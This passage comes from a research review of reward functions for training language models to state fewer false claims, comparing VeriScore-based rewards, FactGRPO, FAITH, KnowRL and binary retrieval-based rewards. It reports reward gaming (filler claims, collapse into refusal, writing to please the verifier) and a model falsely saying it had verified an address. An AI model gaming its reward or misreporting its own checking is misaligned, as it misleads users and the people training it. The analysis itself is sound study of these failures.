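| FinLLM-Eval (finance) | 34.6% | 92.5% (57.9) | 49.6% (77.4) |

The model trained with the fixed bonus gave far more answers containing an error, but on two of the three tests its answers also kept much more information. Fuller answers are more likely to fail the main measure, because one unsupported claim fails the whole text. A reader who wanted as many true claims as possible might prefer the fixed-bonus model.

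The same experiments suggest that how credit is added up matters more than where it is placed. Li and colleagues also trained a model with a single reward for the whole answer, equal to the share of its claims that were correct. On the finance test, 91.7% of this model's answers had no unsupported claim, almost as many as with balanced credit and far more than with the precisely placed +1. The model trained with balanced credit kept more information than the single-reward model on the finance test (57.9 against 51.1), but slightly less on RAGTruth (71.1 against 73.8).

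## Rewards that count true claims, and a test of their gains

A developer can also give the whole answer a single reward, calculated from verdicts on its claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built such a reward at Meta and described it in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026). They reported that a small model trained with it made more true claims and about half as many false ones. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce this method and four others, and found no substantial gain over the untrained model.

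### A reward with three terms

During training, VeriScore counts an answer's checkable claims and how many of them a web search supports. If F of the T claims have support, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

B is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. The model must reason first and then answer, and an answer that breaks this format gets −1 instead.

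The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims. Because precision alone rewards saying little, Chen and colleagues added the second term, which increases the reward with each supported claim, but by less for each additional one.

They added the third term because the other two do not take the question into account. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. A model that answered every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article would also score well on the first two terms.

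### When another claim pays

Suppose only the first term counts. Adding a claim that has probability p of being true changes the expected reward from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2). This is an increase when (F + p)(T + 1) > F(T + 2), which simplifies to p > F/(T + 1). The break-even probability is therefore the answer's current reward.

In the example of five likely claims and three guesses, the five-claim answer has an expected reward of 4.75/6, or 0.79, and the eight-claim answer has 6.25/9, or 0.69, so adding the three guesses still lowers the expected reward. But a sixth claim with a 0.9 chance of being true would raise the five-claim answer's expected reward, whereas under plain precision it would need a chance above 0.95. The added 1 makes the rule favor detail slightly more, even when λ is 0.

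It also means that a filler claim always pays. F can't be larger than T, so the break-even probability is never higher than T/(T + 1). In an answer with 20 claims, any claim with more than a 20/21 chance of being true raises the expected reward, however good the other claims are and whether or not it helps the reader. A claim that is certain to be true raises it by

(T + 1 − F)/((T + 1)(T + 2)).

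The numerator of this fraction is the number of unsupported claims plus one, so filler raises the reward most for answers with many errors. Adding one filler claim that is certain to be true raises the reward by 0.002 if all 20 claims in the answer are true, and by 0.024 if 10 of them are false. Ten filler claims would raise the eight-claim answer from 0.69 to 0.86, which is higher than the reward for the five-claim answer that left out the guesses.

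An answer with no claims gets 0 from the first term, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. A model can therefore increase its reward by adding any claim that might be true to an answer such as "I know nothing about this subject", and it gains most by adding something obvious.

The other two terms change these incentives only modestly at the weights Chen and colleagues tried. For an answer with five true claims, setting λ to 0.1 lowers the break-even probability from 0.83 to 0.75, and setting λ to 0.01 lowers it to 0.82. With μ at 0.1, an irrelevant answer that scores 0.9 on the first term and loses the comparison still gets a higher total reward than a relevant one that scores 0.7 and wins it.

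### The published gains

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model released in 2024. They first trained it to imitate about 3,000 sample answers, then applied reinforcement learning with about 4,000 other questions. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The last column shows the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

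| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| First term only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| With detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| With relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

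Their main model uses the fourth row, which has no detail term. Its precision is 23.1 points above the untrained model's. Imitating the sample answers accounted for 10.9 of those points but cut the number of supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised that number to 29.0.

In the second row, the number of supported claims went up, although one might expect a precision reward to produce short answers. The increase fits the arithmetic above, since the added 1 rewards a longer answer over a shorter one of equal precision. But GPT-4o judged these answers worse than the untrained model's. Adding a small bonus for detail raised the number of supported claims again and gave the highest precision in the table, but GPT-4o judged the resulting answers the worst of all. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were correct but had little to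 do with the question.

It is hard to tell whether the main model's gain is as large as it looks. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, citing cost. They used VeriScore both to supply the reward and to measure the result, although with a different language model inside it for each.

VeriScore also doesn't penalize false statements the model makes about its own checking while reasoning, because it scores only the final answer. In one of the paper's samples, the trained model had no search tool, yet while reasoning about the address of Bellevue Hospital in New York it wrote that the address should be correct "as I've verified it before".

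### Five methods, retrained

Amatya and colleagues chose five methods whose reported gains came from tests with different models, questions and measures. FLAME ranks pairs of answers by precision and trains the model to prefer the better one. FactAlign labels an answer good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and also labels single sentences. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning on short questions with known answers. The fifth is the method of Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.

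Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each result with its original kind of model and data, and none reproduced in full. FLAME's biographies were more factual than those from standard training, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. Its developers had also reported no loss of helpfulness, but in the repeat an AI judge preferred its answers to those from standard training only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model scored 2.68 points higher than its starting model, but a version that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves, without some of the original data, scored 2.64 points lower.

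KnowRL's released model refused 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions and answered two correctly, down from nine before training. Its score leaves out refusals, so the score still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, more than the published gain.

For a fair comparison, Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and gave every version the same four tests. The table covers two of these tests, SimpleQA and a set of 490 biographies. In the last column, supported claims earn credit only if a language model also judged them relevant.

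| Model | Abstained on SimpleQA (%) | Correct when it answered (%) | Claims per biography | Biography precision (%) | Precision, relevant claims only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.2 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| FLAME | 85.1 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 81.3 | 17.1 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 82.2 | 18.0 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| FactGRPO | 41.4 | 8.9 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
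| FAITH | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. One was FAITH's precision on relevant claims, from answers that averaged about half a claim each. The other was FactGRPO's F1@K for relevant claims in biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342 with K set to 20. The gain was no longer significant with K set to 23.

### More answers, fewer of them right

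FactGRPO's behavior on SimpleQA changed much more than its precision. The untrained model attempted 188 of the 1,000 questions and got 34 right and 154 wrong. After training, it attempted 586 and got 52 right and 534 wrong. Plain accuracy rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but wrong answers increased by 380. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives −12 before training and −48 after.

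The reward did not cause FactGRPO's drop in abstention, even though its main term gives nothing to an answer with no claims. Amatya and colleagues also tested each model after it had imitated the sample answers and before any reinforcement learning. By then, FactGRPO's abstention rate had already fallen to 41.6% and its accuracy on attempted questions to 9.2%. Later training with the reward did not reverse the drop in abstention.

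The sample answers are a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues mostly used general questions, such as how credit card interest works, which seldom require a model to say that it doesn't know. They also kept the most precise of ten answers to each question, which would rarely have been one where the model declined to answer.

The model's abstention rate rose from 10.8% to 36.8% on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so it did not become bolder on every test. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. These changes also came before the reward was applied.

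### One-word biographies

FAITH's biographies averaged 3 words, down from 274 for the untrained model. Here too the change came from the imitation stage, which used short reference answers from quiz-style datasets. Reinforcement learning left the average at 3 words.

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the task as giving a short answer to a factual question, and they trained and tested on such questions. Amatya and colleagues also included biographies, which require long answers, because the paper presents FAITH as a method for making language models factual in general. The biography results are a good reason not to take that description literally, but they provide little evidence about how FAITH performs on short factual questions. On those questions, Amatya and colleagues measured an average gain from reinforcement learning of 0.33 points in a partial rerun without FAITH's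 document-search stage, compared with 1.20 in the original paper.

To handle uncertainty, FAITH has the model answer each question six times before training. If at least one answer is right, Dong and colleagues count the model as having the knowledge, and if the answers all mean the same thing, they count it as honest. Each of the four combinations of knowledge and honesty has a bonus or penalty of +2, +1, −1 or −2. The reward is that number, plus 1 if the new answer is correct.

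As the formula is written, the bonus depends on the question and not on the new answer. It adds the same amount whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or refuses, so it can't make one response score higher than another. The rest of the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so guessing never scores lower than refusing. Dong and colleagues credit refusals when they evaluate the model, but the reward has no term for them. In the rerun on FAITH's datasets, the model almost never refused, even though the method's estimator classified between 17% and 56% of the questions as ones the model couldn't answer.

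An answer is also labeled correct if the reference answer contains it, so "Philip" would pass as the husband of Mary I if the reference were "Philip of Spain". Amatya and colleagues point out that this can credit incomplete answers but doesn't by itself favor short answers over full ones.

### Two-thirds confidence

KnowRL does reward refusing. A correct answer scores 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If an answer has probability p of being right, it scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which beats refusing only when p is above 2/3. If each of the eight claims in the example were a separate question, the model would do best to answer the five likely ones and refuse the three guesses.

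Another part of the reward weakens this. KnowRL gives a wrong answer some credit for true claims in its reasoning. If that credit equals f, the share of claims that are supported, a wrong answer scores f − 1, and the break-even probability becomes (2 − f)/(3 − f). This probability falls to 0.6 when half the claims are supported and to 0.5 when all of them are. A model could recover part of the penalty for a wrong answer by filling its reasoning with true statements.

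The model's behavior depended heavily on training settings. Four of Amatya and colleagues' five runs ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. The fifth used both the paper's learning rate and an initial imitation stage, and refused only 0.2%. Its average reward was about −0.64, although a refusal would have earned at least 0 even with the penalty for bad formatting. The runs that "collapsed" had therefore learned a better strategy for this reward than the run that behaved as published, because under a two-thirds threshold, a model that gets most questions wrong scores better by refusing nearly all of them.

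On biographies, where no reference answer exists, KnowRL's answers got longer and less precise. The model never produced the tags that the reward requires, and the fact checker looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which an open-ended request doesn't supply.

FactAlign's F1@100 encourages guessing, as F1@K does with any large K. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small Gemma model that scored 0.428 before training. At that score, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's probability of being supported is above about 0.21, half the model's score. After training, the model's answers were shorter but contained more claims per 100 words (10.0, up from 7.7), and unsupported claims had increased faster than supported ones.

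### Filler in biographies

Amatya and colleagues found at least one filler claim in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and some biographies contained little else. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, an early version of the model wrote that it had no information and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the same version wrote that it couldn't find much, suggested that the user might mean the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, and described her career instead. That answer scored 0.67 on the same term.

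In both answers, the useful part was the admission of ignorance, which received no reward. Nearly all the reward came from the unwanted facts after it. Across the biographies, average reward rose with the number of filler claims.

That doesn't show that the reward taught the model to write filler, because all the methods that produced long answers did it, in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies, and FactGRPO's rate of 36% was the lowest among them. When irrelevant claims stopped earning credit, FactGRPO's precision on biographies fell by 4.1 points, less than the untrained model's 6.8. On a second set of questions, taken from ordinary requests to a chatbot, FactGRPO's precision fell more than the untrained model's, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7. Chen and colleagues' own comparison, in which more supported claims went along with fewer wins, is still the stronger evidence that training on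 these rewards can increase filler.

The obvious fix is to reward only relevant claims. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) removes trivially true sentences by checking each one against the question alone. This check should remove "Diego Suarez is a garden designer" when the question already includes that fact, but it probably won't remove a fact about soil, because the question doesn't include it.

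The bonus for beating a reference answer should also help, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But Amatya and colleagues, who had left it out of their first FactGRPO run by mistake, repeated the run with it and got nearly the same results. The judge preferred the new model's answers in about a third of cases, which added 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3.

### What the scores themselves can support

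Amatya and colleagues also checked the scoring methods and found that several choices a researcher makes before any training changed the scores more than the training did. For the models that wrote long answers, removing credit for irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the chatbot requests. Extracting claims twice from the same answers gave identical lists less than half the time.

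The source of evidence mattered most. Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The switch also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it, so a test that used only Wikipedia could have made the method look like a modest success.

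Two of the authors then labeled the same 300 claims by hand, 50 from each version of the model, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, their labels matched VeriScore's verdict on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. They also judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. One answer had listed song titles, and VeriScore had counted bare titles as supported facts.

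Used as a training signal, this checker would rarely reward false claims but would often penalize claims supported by the evidence it was given.

The filler figures are less reliable. The two annotators agreed with 99% of the relevance filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, even though they were told to call a claim irrelevant when unsure. The true share of biographies with filler is therefore probably below 36%.

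### A tenth of the training

The comparison is too small to show that the five methods don't work. It used one model with 8 billion parameters and trained it once with each method, so the variation between runs is unknown. Amatya and colleagues also trained small add-on matrices, called adapters, instead of updating the whole model. Adapters take less computation to train but may limit what the model can learn.

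The limits are most serious for FactGRPO, which got 400 training steps where Chen and colleagues used about 3,700. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, too little to show what training on this reward leads to. Amatya and colleagues say the run tests a tenth of the budget, not the method. In this run, the number of supported claims fell, and precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the chatbot requests, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5.

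However, the small adapters and short runs can't explain everything. Sampling the reward at a tenth of its budget can neither confirm nor rule out the published gain, but abstention and length had already changed sharply in the imitation stage, so a longer run would have started with those changes.

*Only Say What You Know* also tested nearly the same reward, with all three terms, as a baseline for its own method. On Llama-3.1-8B, recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6% while precision hardly changed (62.9% to 63.0%), so the model said more but was no more accurate per claim. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, recall rose by 10 points and precision fell by 2. The combined score changed little on three Qwen models, falling slightly on the two smaller ones and rising by 1.7 points on the largest. These results may understate the reward's benefit, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method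 than their own, but they are very different from the 23-point gain in precision that Chen and colleagues reported.

An answer with more supported claims may not be more useful either. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist of the points a good answer to each question should cover. They trained Qwen3-4B on a version of Chen and colleagues' reward that replaces the precision term with a stricter one and keeps the bonuses for detail and for beating a reference answer. The number of factual sentences per answer rose from 16.0 to 19.9, but coverage of the checklist fell from 0.459 to 0.418. The bonus for detail rewards any supported sentence, so the model could get it without including what the user had asked for.

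### Rewarding what the model already knows

A checklist can also come from the model's own knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, had the untrained model answer each question eight times, extracted the claims and kept those that Wikipedia supported. They then removed duplicates and unimportant items, which left a list of true claims the model could produce about the question. One part of the reward is the share of this list that a new answer covers. Another is the share of attempted items the answer gets right, and a third is the average score a separate truthfulness model gives all the answer's claims.

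The truthfulness score and the checklist parts of the reward each had the expected effect on Qwen2.5-14B when used separately. On a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the untrained model had a recall of 0.661 and a precision of 0.435. Training on the truthfulness score alone raised precision to 0.724 but cut recall to 0.369. Training on the two checklist parts alone raised recall to 0.678 and lowered precision to 0.424. Training on all three raised both measures, with recall at 0.681 and precision at 0.552.

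This reward handles filler better than a simple count does. A fact about soil isn't on the list for Diego Suarez, so it earns nothing there. Filler can still raise the average truthfulness score, though Li and colleagues also penalize long answers.

This reward comes closer than the others in this group to measuring whether the model had grounds for a claim, but it doesn't fully measure that, because a claim can get onto the list by appearing in just one of the eight answers. If the model gave seven wrong years for Mary's wedding and wrote 1554 once, the list could include 1554, and training would then reward the model for stating a lucky guess as a fact.

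## A reward only for answers with no detected error

Rewards that count claims give partial credit to partly false answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead tested a binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR), which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of web documents, and 0 if it finds any. In their experiments, training with binary RAR removed more false claims than training with a reward based on the share of supported claims, and an AI judge rated the resulting answers almost as highly as the original model's.

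### One contradiction, no reward

The training questions came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 picked out those whose answers contained checkable facts. For each question, the researchers searched Google using the WildChat answer, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped the question if they had fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight saved passages that best match the model's new answer. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the question, the whole answer and the passages together and returns a 1 or a 0.

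The verifier is instructed not to count omissions as errors, and to pass claims the passages don't mention as long as the passages don't contradict them. Wrong dates, names and numbers do count as contradictions. The biography of Mary I therefore scores 0, and correcting only the wedding year would leave it at 0 because it also names the wrong mother. With both errors corrected it would score 1, even if the model added a claim the passages don't mention, such as that Mary disliked oysters.

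Checking the whole answer at once made training two to four times faster than checking each claim separately, but it leaves the verifier with less evidence. The eight passages total at most 4,096 tokens for the entire answer, while the claim-share reward in the same study used up to 1,024 tokens for each claim. In a long answer, some errors may concern facts that none of the passages covers.

### Silence earns full marks

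Suppose an answer has probability A of containing no error. Adding an independent claim with probability p of being true changes the expected reward from A to Ap, which is lower unless p is 1, so the break-even probability is 1. With a perfect verifier, the expected reward is 0.77 for the five-claim answer in the running example, 0.10 for the eight-claim answer, and 1 for an answer with no claims.

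If the verifier misses some errors, guessing still lowers the expected reward, but by less. When the verifier catches a share d of false claims, adding a claim that has probability p of being true multiplies the expected reward by 1 − d(1 − p), which is still below 1. If it catches half of all errors, the expected reward is 0.88 for the five-claim answer and 0.37 for the eight-claim answer. By contrast, missed errors could make guessing raise the expected reward with the inattentive rater who added a point per claim.

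False alarms are a bigger problem for long answers. A verifier that wrongly flags 1% of true claims would fail about 5% of completely accurate answers with five claims, and about 26% of those with 30.

The pressure to leave out a guess also depends on the rest of the answer. Adding a claim with a 0.5 chance of being true lowers the expected reward of the five-claim answer by 0.39, but that of the eight-claim answer by only 0.05, since that answer will probably fail anyway. A model that makes many errors per answer gains almost nothing by removing one of them. GRPO makes this worse. It compared eight answers per question in this study, and if all eight fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the reward. Eight versions of the eight-claim answer, with independent guesses, would all fail 44% of the time.

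A model could collect the full reward every time by making no claims. Only the KL penalty, with its pull towards the model's starting behaviour, keeps content in the answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard result that the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

a(y) e^(r(y)/β)

where a(y) is the answer's probability before training, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

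In the running example, the outcome depends heavily on β. Suppose the model originally gives the eight-claim version 80% of the time, the five-claim version 15% of the time and no claims 5% of the time. It can choose between versions but can't distinguish its true guesses from its false ones, so we use each version's expected reward.

| | Eight claims | Five claims | No claims |
|---|---|---|---|
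| Before training | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Strong penalty (β = 1) | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Medium penalty (β = 0.2) | 8% | 45% | 47% |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.05) | 0% | 3% | 97% |

Dymetman points out that, without a penalty, a binary reward can't distinguish a model that repeats one safe answer from a model that keeps its full range of correct ones. In theory, a very weak penalty would preserve that range by removing the answers that fail and keeping the rest in their original proportions, but only if the model can tell which answers would fail. When it can't, he argues, weakening the penalty pushes it towards a handful of outputs that nearly always pass. His argument is theoretical, with a toy experiment, and mainly concerns reasoning problems. On factual questions, "I don't know" is an obvious example of an output that nearly always passes.

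Chen, Asai and colleagues saw the problem when they set β to 0.001. The model learned to write short, uninformative answers, which rarely contained errors but did worse on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with a reference model's. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. (These values aren't comparable with those in the table, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.)

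Oddly, their main run with Qwen3-8B set β to 0.001, the value that failed in this test, while the run with the smaller Qwen3-4B used 0.003. These settings would be consistent if the test used the smaller model, but then the right value of β would differ between two closely related models. As a second safeguard, the researchers would stop training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. A developer who copied the reward without these precautions could easily end up with a model that says very little.

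### Fewer false claims, and answers people might still want

The researchers compared Binary RAR with four other ways to train the same models. In the first, the model imitated the most factual of its own answers. In the second, it learned to prefer its more factual answers to its less factual ones. The other two used reinforcement learning, and the reward was either an AI judge's score for overall quality or the share of supported claims.

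The error rates below are the average share of unsupported claims on two sets of questions. One set asks for biographies, and the other, WildHallucinations, covers a wider range of often obscure subjects. The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates.

| Training | Qwen3-8B error rate (%) | Qwen3-8B AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B error rate (%) | Qwen3-4B AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 54.7 | 66.2 | 41.7 |
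| Imitation | 60.9 | 55.7 | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| AI judge's score | 65.4 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 42.3 |
| Claim share | 40.6 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 38.4 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 43.0 |

Training on the AI judge's score made both models less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, so getting the fact right added little to the model's reward.

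On Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR has a small lead in accuracy over the claim-share reward, which comes almost entirely from biographies (45.8% against 51.7%). On WildHallucinations the two were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The difference is much larger on AlpacaEval, where the model lost 12.5 points with claim share and 0.8 with Binary RAR. The model's average score over ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and coding, was 61.6 before training, 59.6 after training with claim share, and 62.2 after training with Binary RAR.

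The claim-share model trained for only about 1,000 steps, while training typically ran for 2,000. The researchers stopped it early to protect its general abilities, but its AlpacaEval score had already fallen by 23%, more than twice their limit. With more training it might have become more accurate than Binary RAR, but its other answers would probably have worsened further.

The test counts a claim as an error if the evidence doesn't support it. This is close to what the claim-share reward measures, so the test should have favoured that reward. Binary RAR did better even though its own reward penalizes only contradictions.

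The model's biographies went from 30.0 claims each to 13.6, but true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so false claims fell from about 21 to 5. Given how the reward is calculated, a larger loss of true claims would be expected, because a model that drops its doubtful claims should lose some that happen to be right.

A likely explanation for this result is that the model stopped making up life stories for people it had no information about, and wrote slightly more about the others. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that it began to express uncertainty about particular people and facts. Averages can't show how often each change happened. A less likely explanation is that the model dropped 16 claims, almost none of them true, because it would have to be remarkably good at recognizing its own errors.

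### The price of abstention

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer. The researchers measured the effect on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. On both, they prompted the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. The shares of correct answers below are calculated from the error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions reported for Qwen3-8B.

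| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

On PopQA, the model gave 2.4 fewer right answers and 44.4 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, or about 18 fewer wrong answers for each right one lost. On GPQA, it gave 4.6 fewer right answers and 21.7 fewer wrong ones, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1.

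Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the trained model scores higher on PopQA when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.05 points, and on GPQA when it is more than about 0.21. Few users would set the penalty lower than that, though someone who can check answers instantly and only wants suggestions might.

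The model mostly gave up answers that would have been wrong. If the net changes are treated as direct replacements, about 5% of the extra abstentions on PopQA replaced a right answer, as did 17% on GPQA, where blind guessing among the four options would score 25%. The model also kept its knowledge. When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy rose slightly on both tests, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

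Chen, Asai and colleagues call this calibrated abstention. It is better than random refusal, but with a break-even probability of 1, a model that maximized the reward would refuse every question it wasn't certain about. The trained model still attempted 45% of PopQA questions and got 60% of those wrong. The KL penalty and the end of training left it somewhere between its original behaviour and refusing every question, and nobody chose that point by deciding how many correct answers it takes to offset a wrong one.

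### Does partial credit invite exploitation?

The researchers blame partial credit for the claim-share model's losses on AlpacaEval. They argue that a score with many levels gives a model many ways to gain a little without writing a better answer. They say the claim-share model could add true but barely relevant facts, or replace details with broad statements that are trivially true. In their example, the model trained on Binary RAR gives detailed, structured advice, while the claim-share model's advice stays general.

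The first part of the argument is sound, since adding true filler to an answer that contains an error raises its share of correct claims. Under Binary RAR, the filler doesn't increase the reward, because an answer with a detected error fails no matter how many of its other claims are true.

All-or-nothing grading, like partial credit, rewards broad statements. "Mary married in the 1550s" is less likely to contradict a document than "Mary married in 1556", so it is the safer choice under either rule. Binary RAR also has its own exploits, since a model can earn the reward by saying nothing, offering opinions instead of facts, or making claims so obscure that no saved page contradicts them.

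That last exploit could be serious. VeriScore found that search results seldom contradict a claim outright and often leave it undecided, so a verifier that rejects only contradicted claims would accept all the undecided ones. Yet unsupported claims in biographies fell sharply under Binary RAR, so the model apparently didn't learn to make claims too obscure to check in this run. A longer run, or one with more questions about poorly documented subjects, might turn out differently.

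Comparing the two rewards can't show whether partial credit was the cause, because they differed in several other ways. The claim-share reward penalized any claim that the saved pages didn't support. The researchers had found those pages by searching with an existing answer, so a true detail missing from that answer could easily lack support. This gives a model an incentive to make general statements that most pages on the subject will support. Binary RAR doesn't create this incentive because it doesn't penalize unsupported details.

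The claim-share reward also appears to have measured only the share of supported claims. In Meta's experiments, adding a bonus for beating a reference answer had prevented a similar loss, so comparing Binary RAR with a reward that included this bonus would have been a harder test.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three variants, and all were worse than Binary RAR at balancing accuracy against the quality of other answers.

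- **A pass mark.** An answer earned 1 if at least about half its claims had support, and 0 otherwise. This is binary but very lenient. Both versions of the running example would pass more than 95% of the time, so the rule gives the model hardly any reason to leave out the three guesses. Its failure shows that two reward levels aren't enough by themselves, but says little about requiring an answer with no errors.
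- **A rating from 0 to 10.** This used the same verifier as Binary RAR and almost the same instructions. But the scale mostly measured how confident the verifier was that the answer contained an error. One clear contradiction earned 3 or 4 points and several earned 0 to 2, however many true claims the answer had. The researchers found that the model learned to write in styles the verifier favoured.
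- **The share of claims without a contradiction.** This removed the penalty for unsupported claims but kept partial credit. The model responded by adding true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

The third variant is the best evidence for their explanation, because it shows that the penalty for unsupported details is not the whole cause. But unlike Binary RAR, it checks extracted claims one at a time. The missing experiment would use the same claim-by-claim checker and give a reward only if it found no contradiction in any claim.

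Even if Binary RAR did better in that experiment, the result would only show a weakness of averages. When partial credit is given for covering a fixed list of points that the question calls for, filler doesn't raise the score.

### What happened in other experiments

The claim-share reward did far better here than in the short reproduction by Amatya and colleagues. They trained adapters at the learning rate the original method used for the whole model. Adapters usually need a higher rate, so their model may barely have changed. Qwen3-8B also had more room to improve, since about 21 of the 30 claims in its average biography were false, and it didn't have the imitation stage that had already changed the other model's behavior.

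The choice of model can't explain everything, though, because *Only Say What You Know* also trained Qwen3-8B with both rewards, and neither raised its precision on biographies.

Wang and colleagues tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward, which gives an answer 1 only if it contains no contradicted or unsupported sentences. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They also tried a mixed reward that weights the all-or-nothing score at 0.5, coverage of a checklist of wanted points at 0.4, and a bonus for beating a reference answer at 0.1.

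| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence (%) | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 21.4 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| All-or-nothing | 41.2 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Mixed | 27.3 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2 |
| Llama 8B, before | 20.6 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 4.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 51.2 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| Mixed | 38.2 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 5.8 |

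The all-or-nothing reward roughly doubled the share of answers with no detected error, but it also made answers less detailed and creative writing worse. In early runs, the Llama model's answers shrank within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a fixed penalty for very short ones. The arithmetic predicts this failure, but under Binary RAR the AlpacaEval score barely changed. The difference may be partly due to the stricter rule, which also fails true claims that the evidence doesn't mention. Training may also have been less constrained to keep the model close to its starting point, as Wang and colleagues list no KL penalty among their main training settings.

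The mixed reward gives partial credit and avoids most of these losses. Suppose the checklist for the running example has eight required points, one for each claim, and counts a point as covered even if the claim about it is wrong. Under their formula, covering every required point gives a coverage score of 0.8. Leaving out the bonus for beating a reference answer, the expected rewards are then:

- no claims: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50
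- five claims: 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.59
- eight claims: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.37

The five-claim answer scores higher than both silence and guessing, even without a KL penalty. That ordering depends on the weights, and a developer who gave coverage much more weight would reward guessing again. The mixed reward also led to far more answers with an unsupported sentence than the all-or-nothing reward, so it would be a poor choice where a single error is unacceptable.

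Partial credit has a clearer advantage when no easy answer earns full marks. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models to write programs that a proof checker can verify. One reward gave credit only for a fully verified program, and the other also gave credit according to how many of the required proofs succeeded. With the same settings and number of training steps, models trained with the all-or-nothing reward produced verified programs 71.0% of the time, compared with 93.5% for those trained with the partial reward. In repairing a program's annotations, the results were almost equal, at 75.2% and 76.7%.

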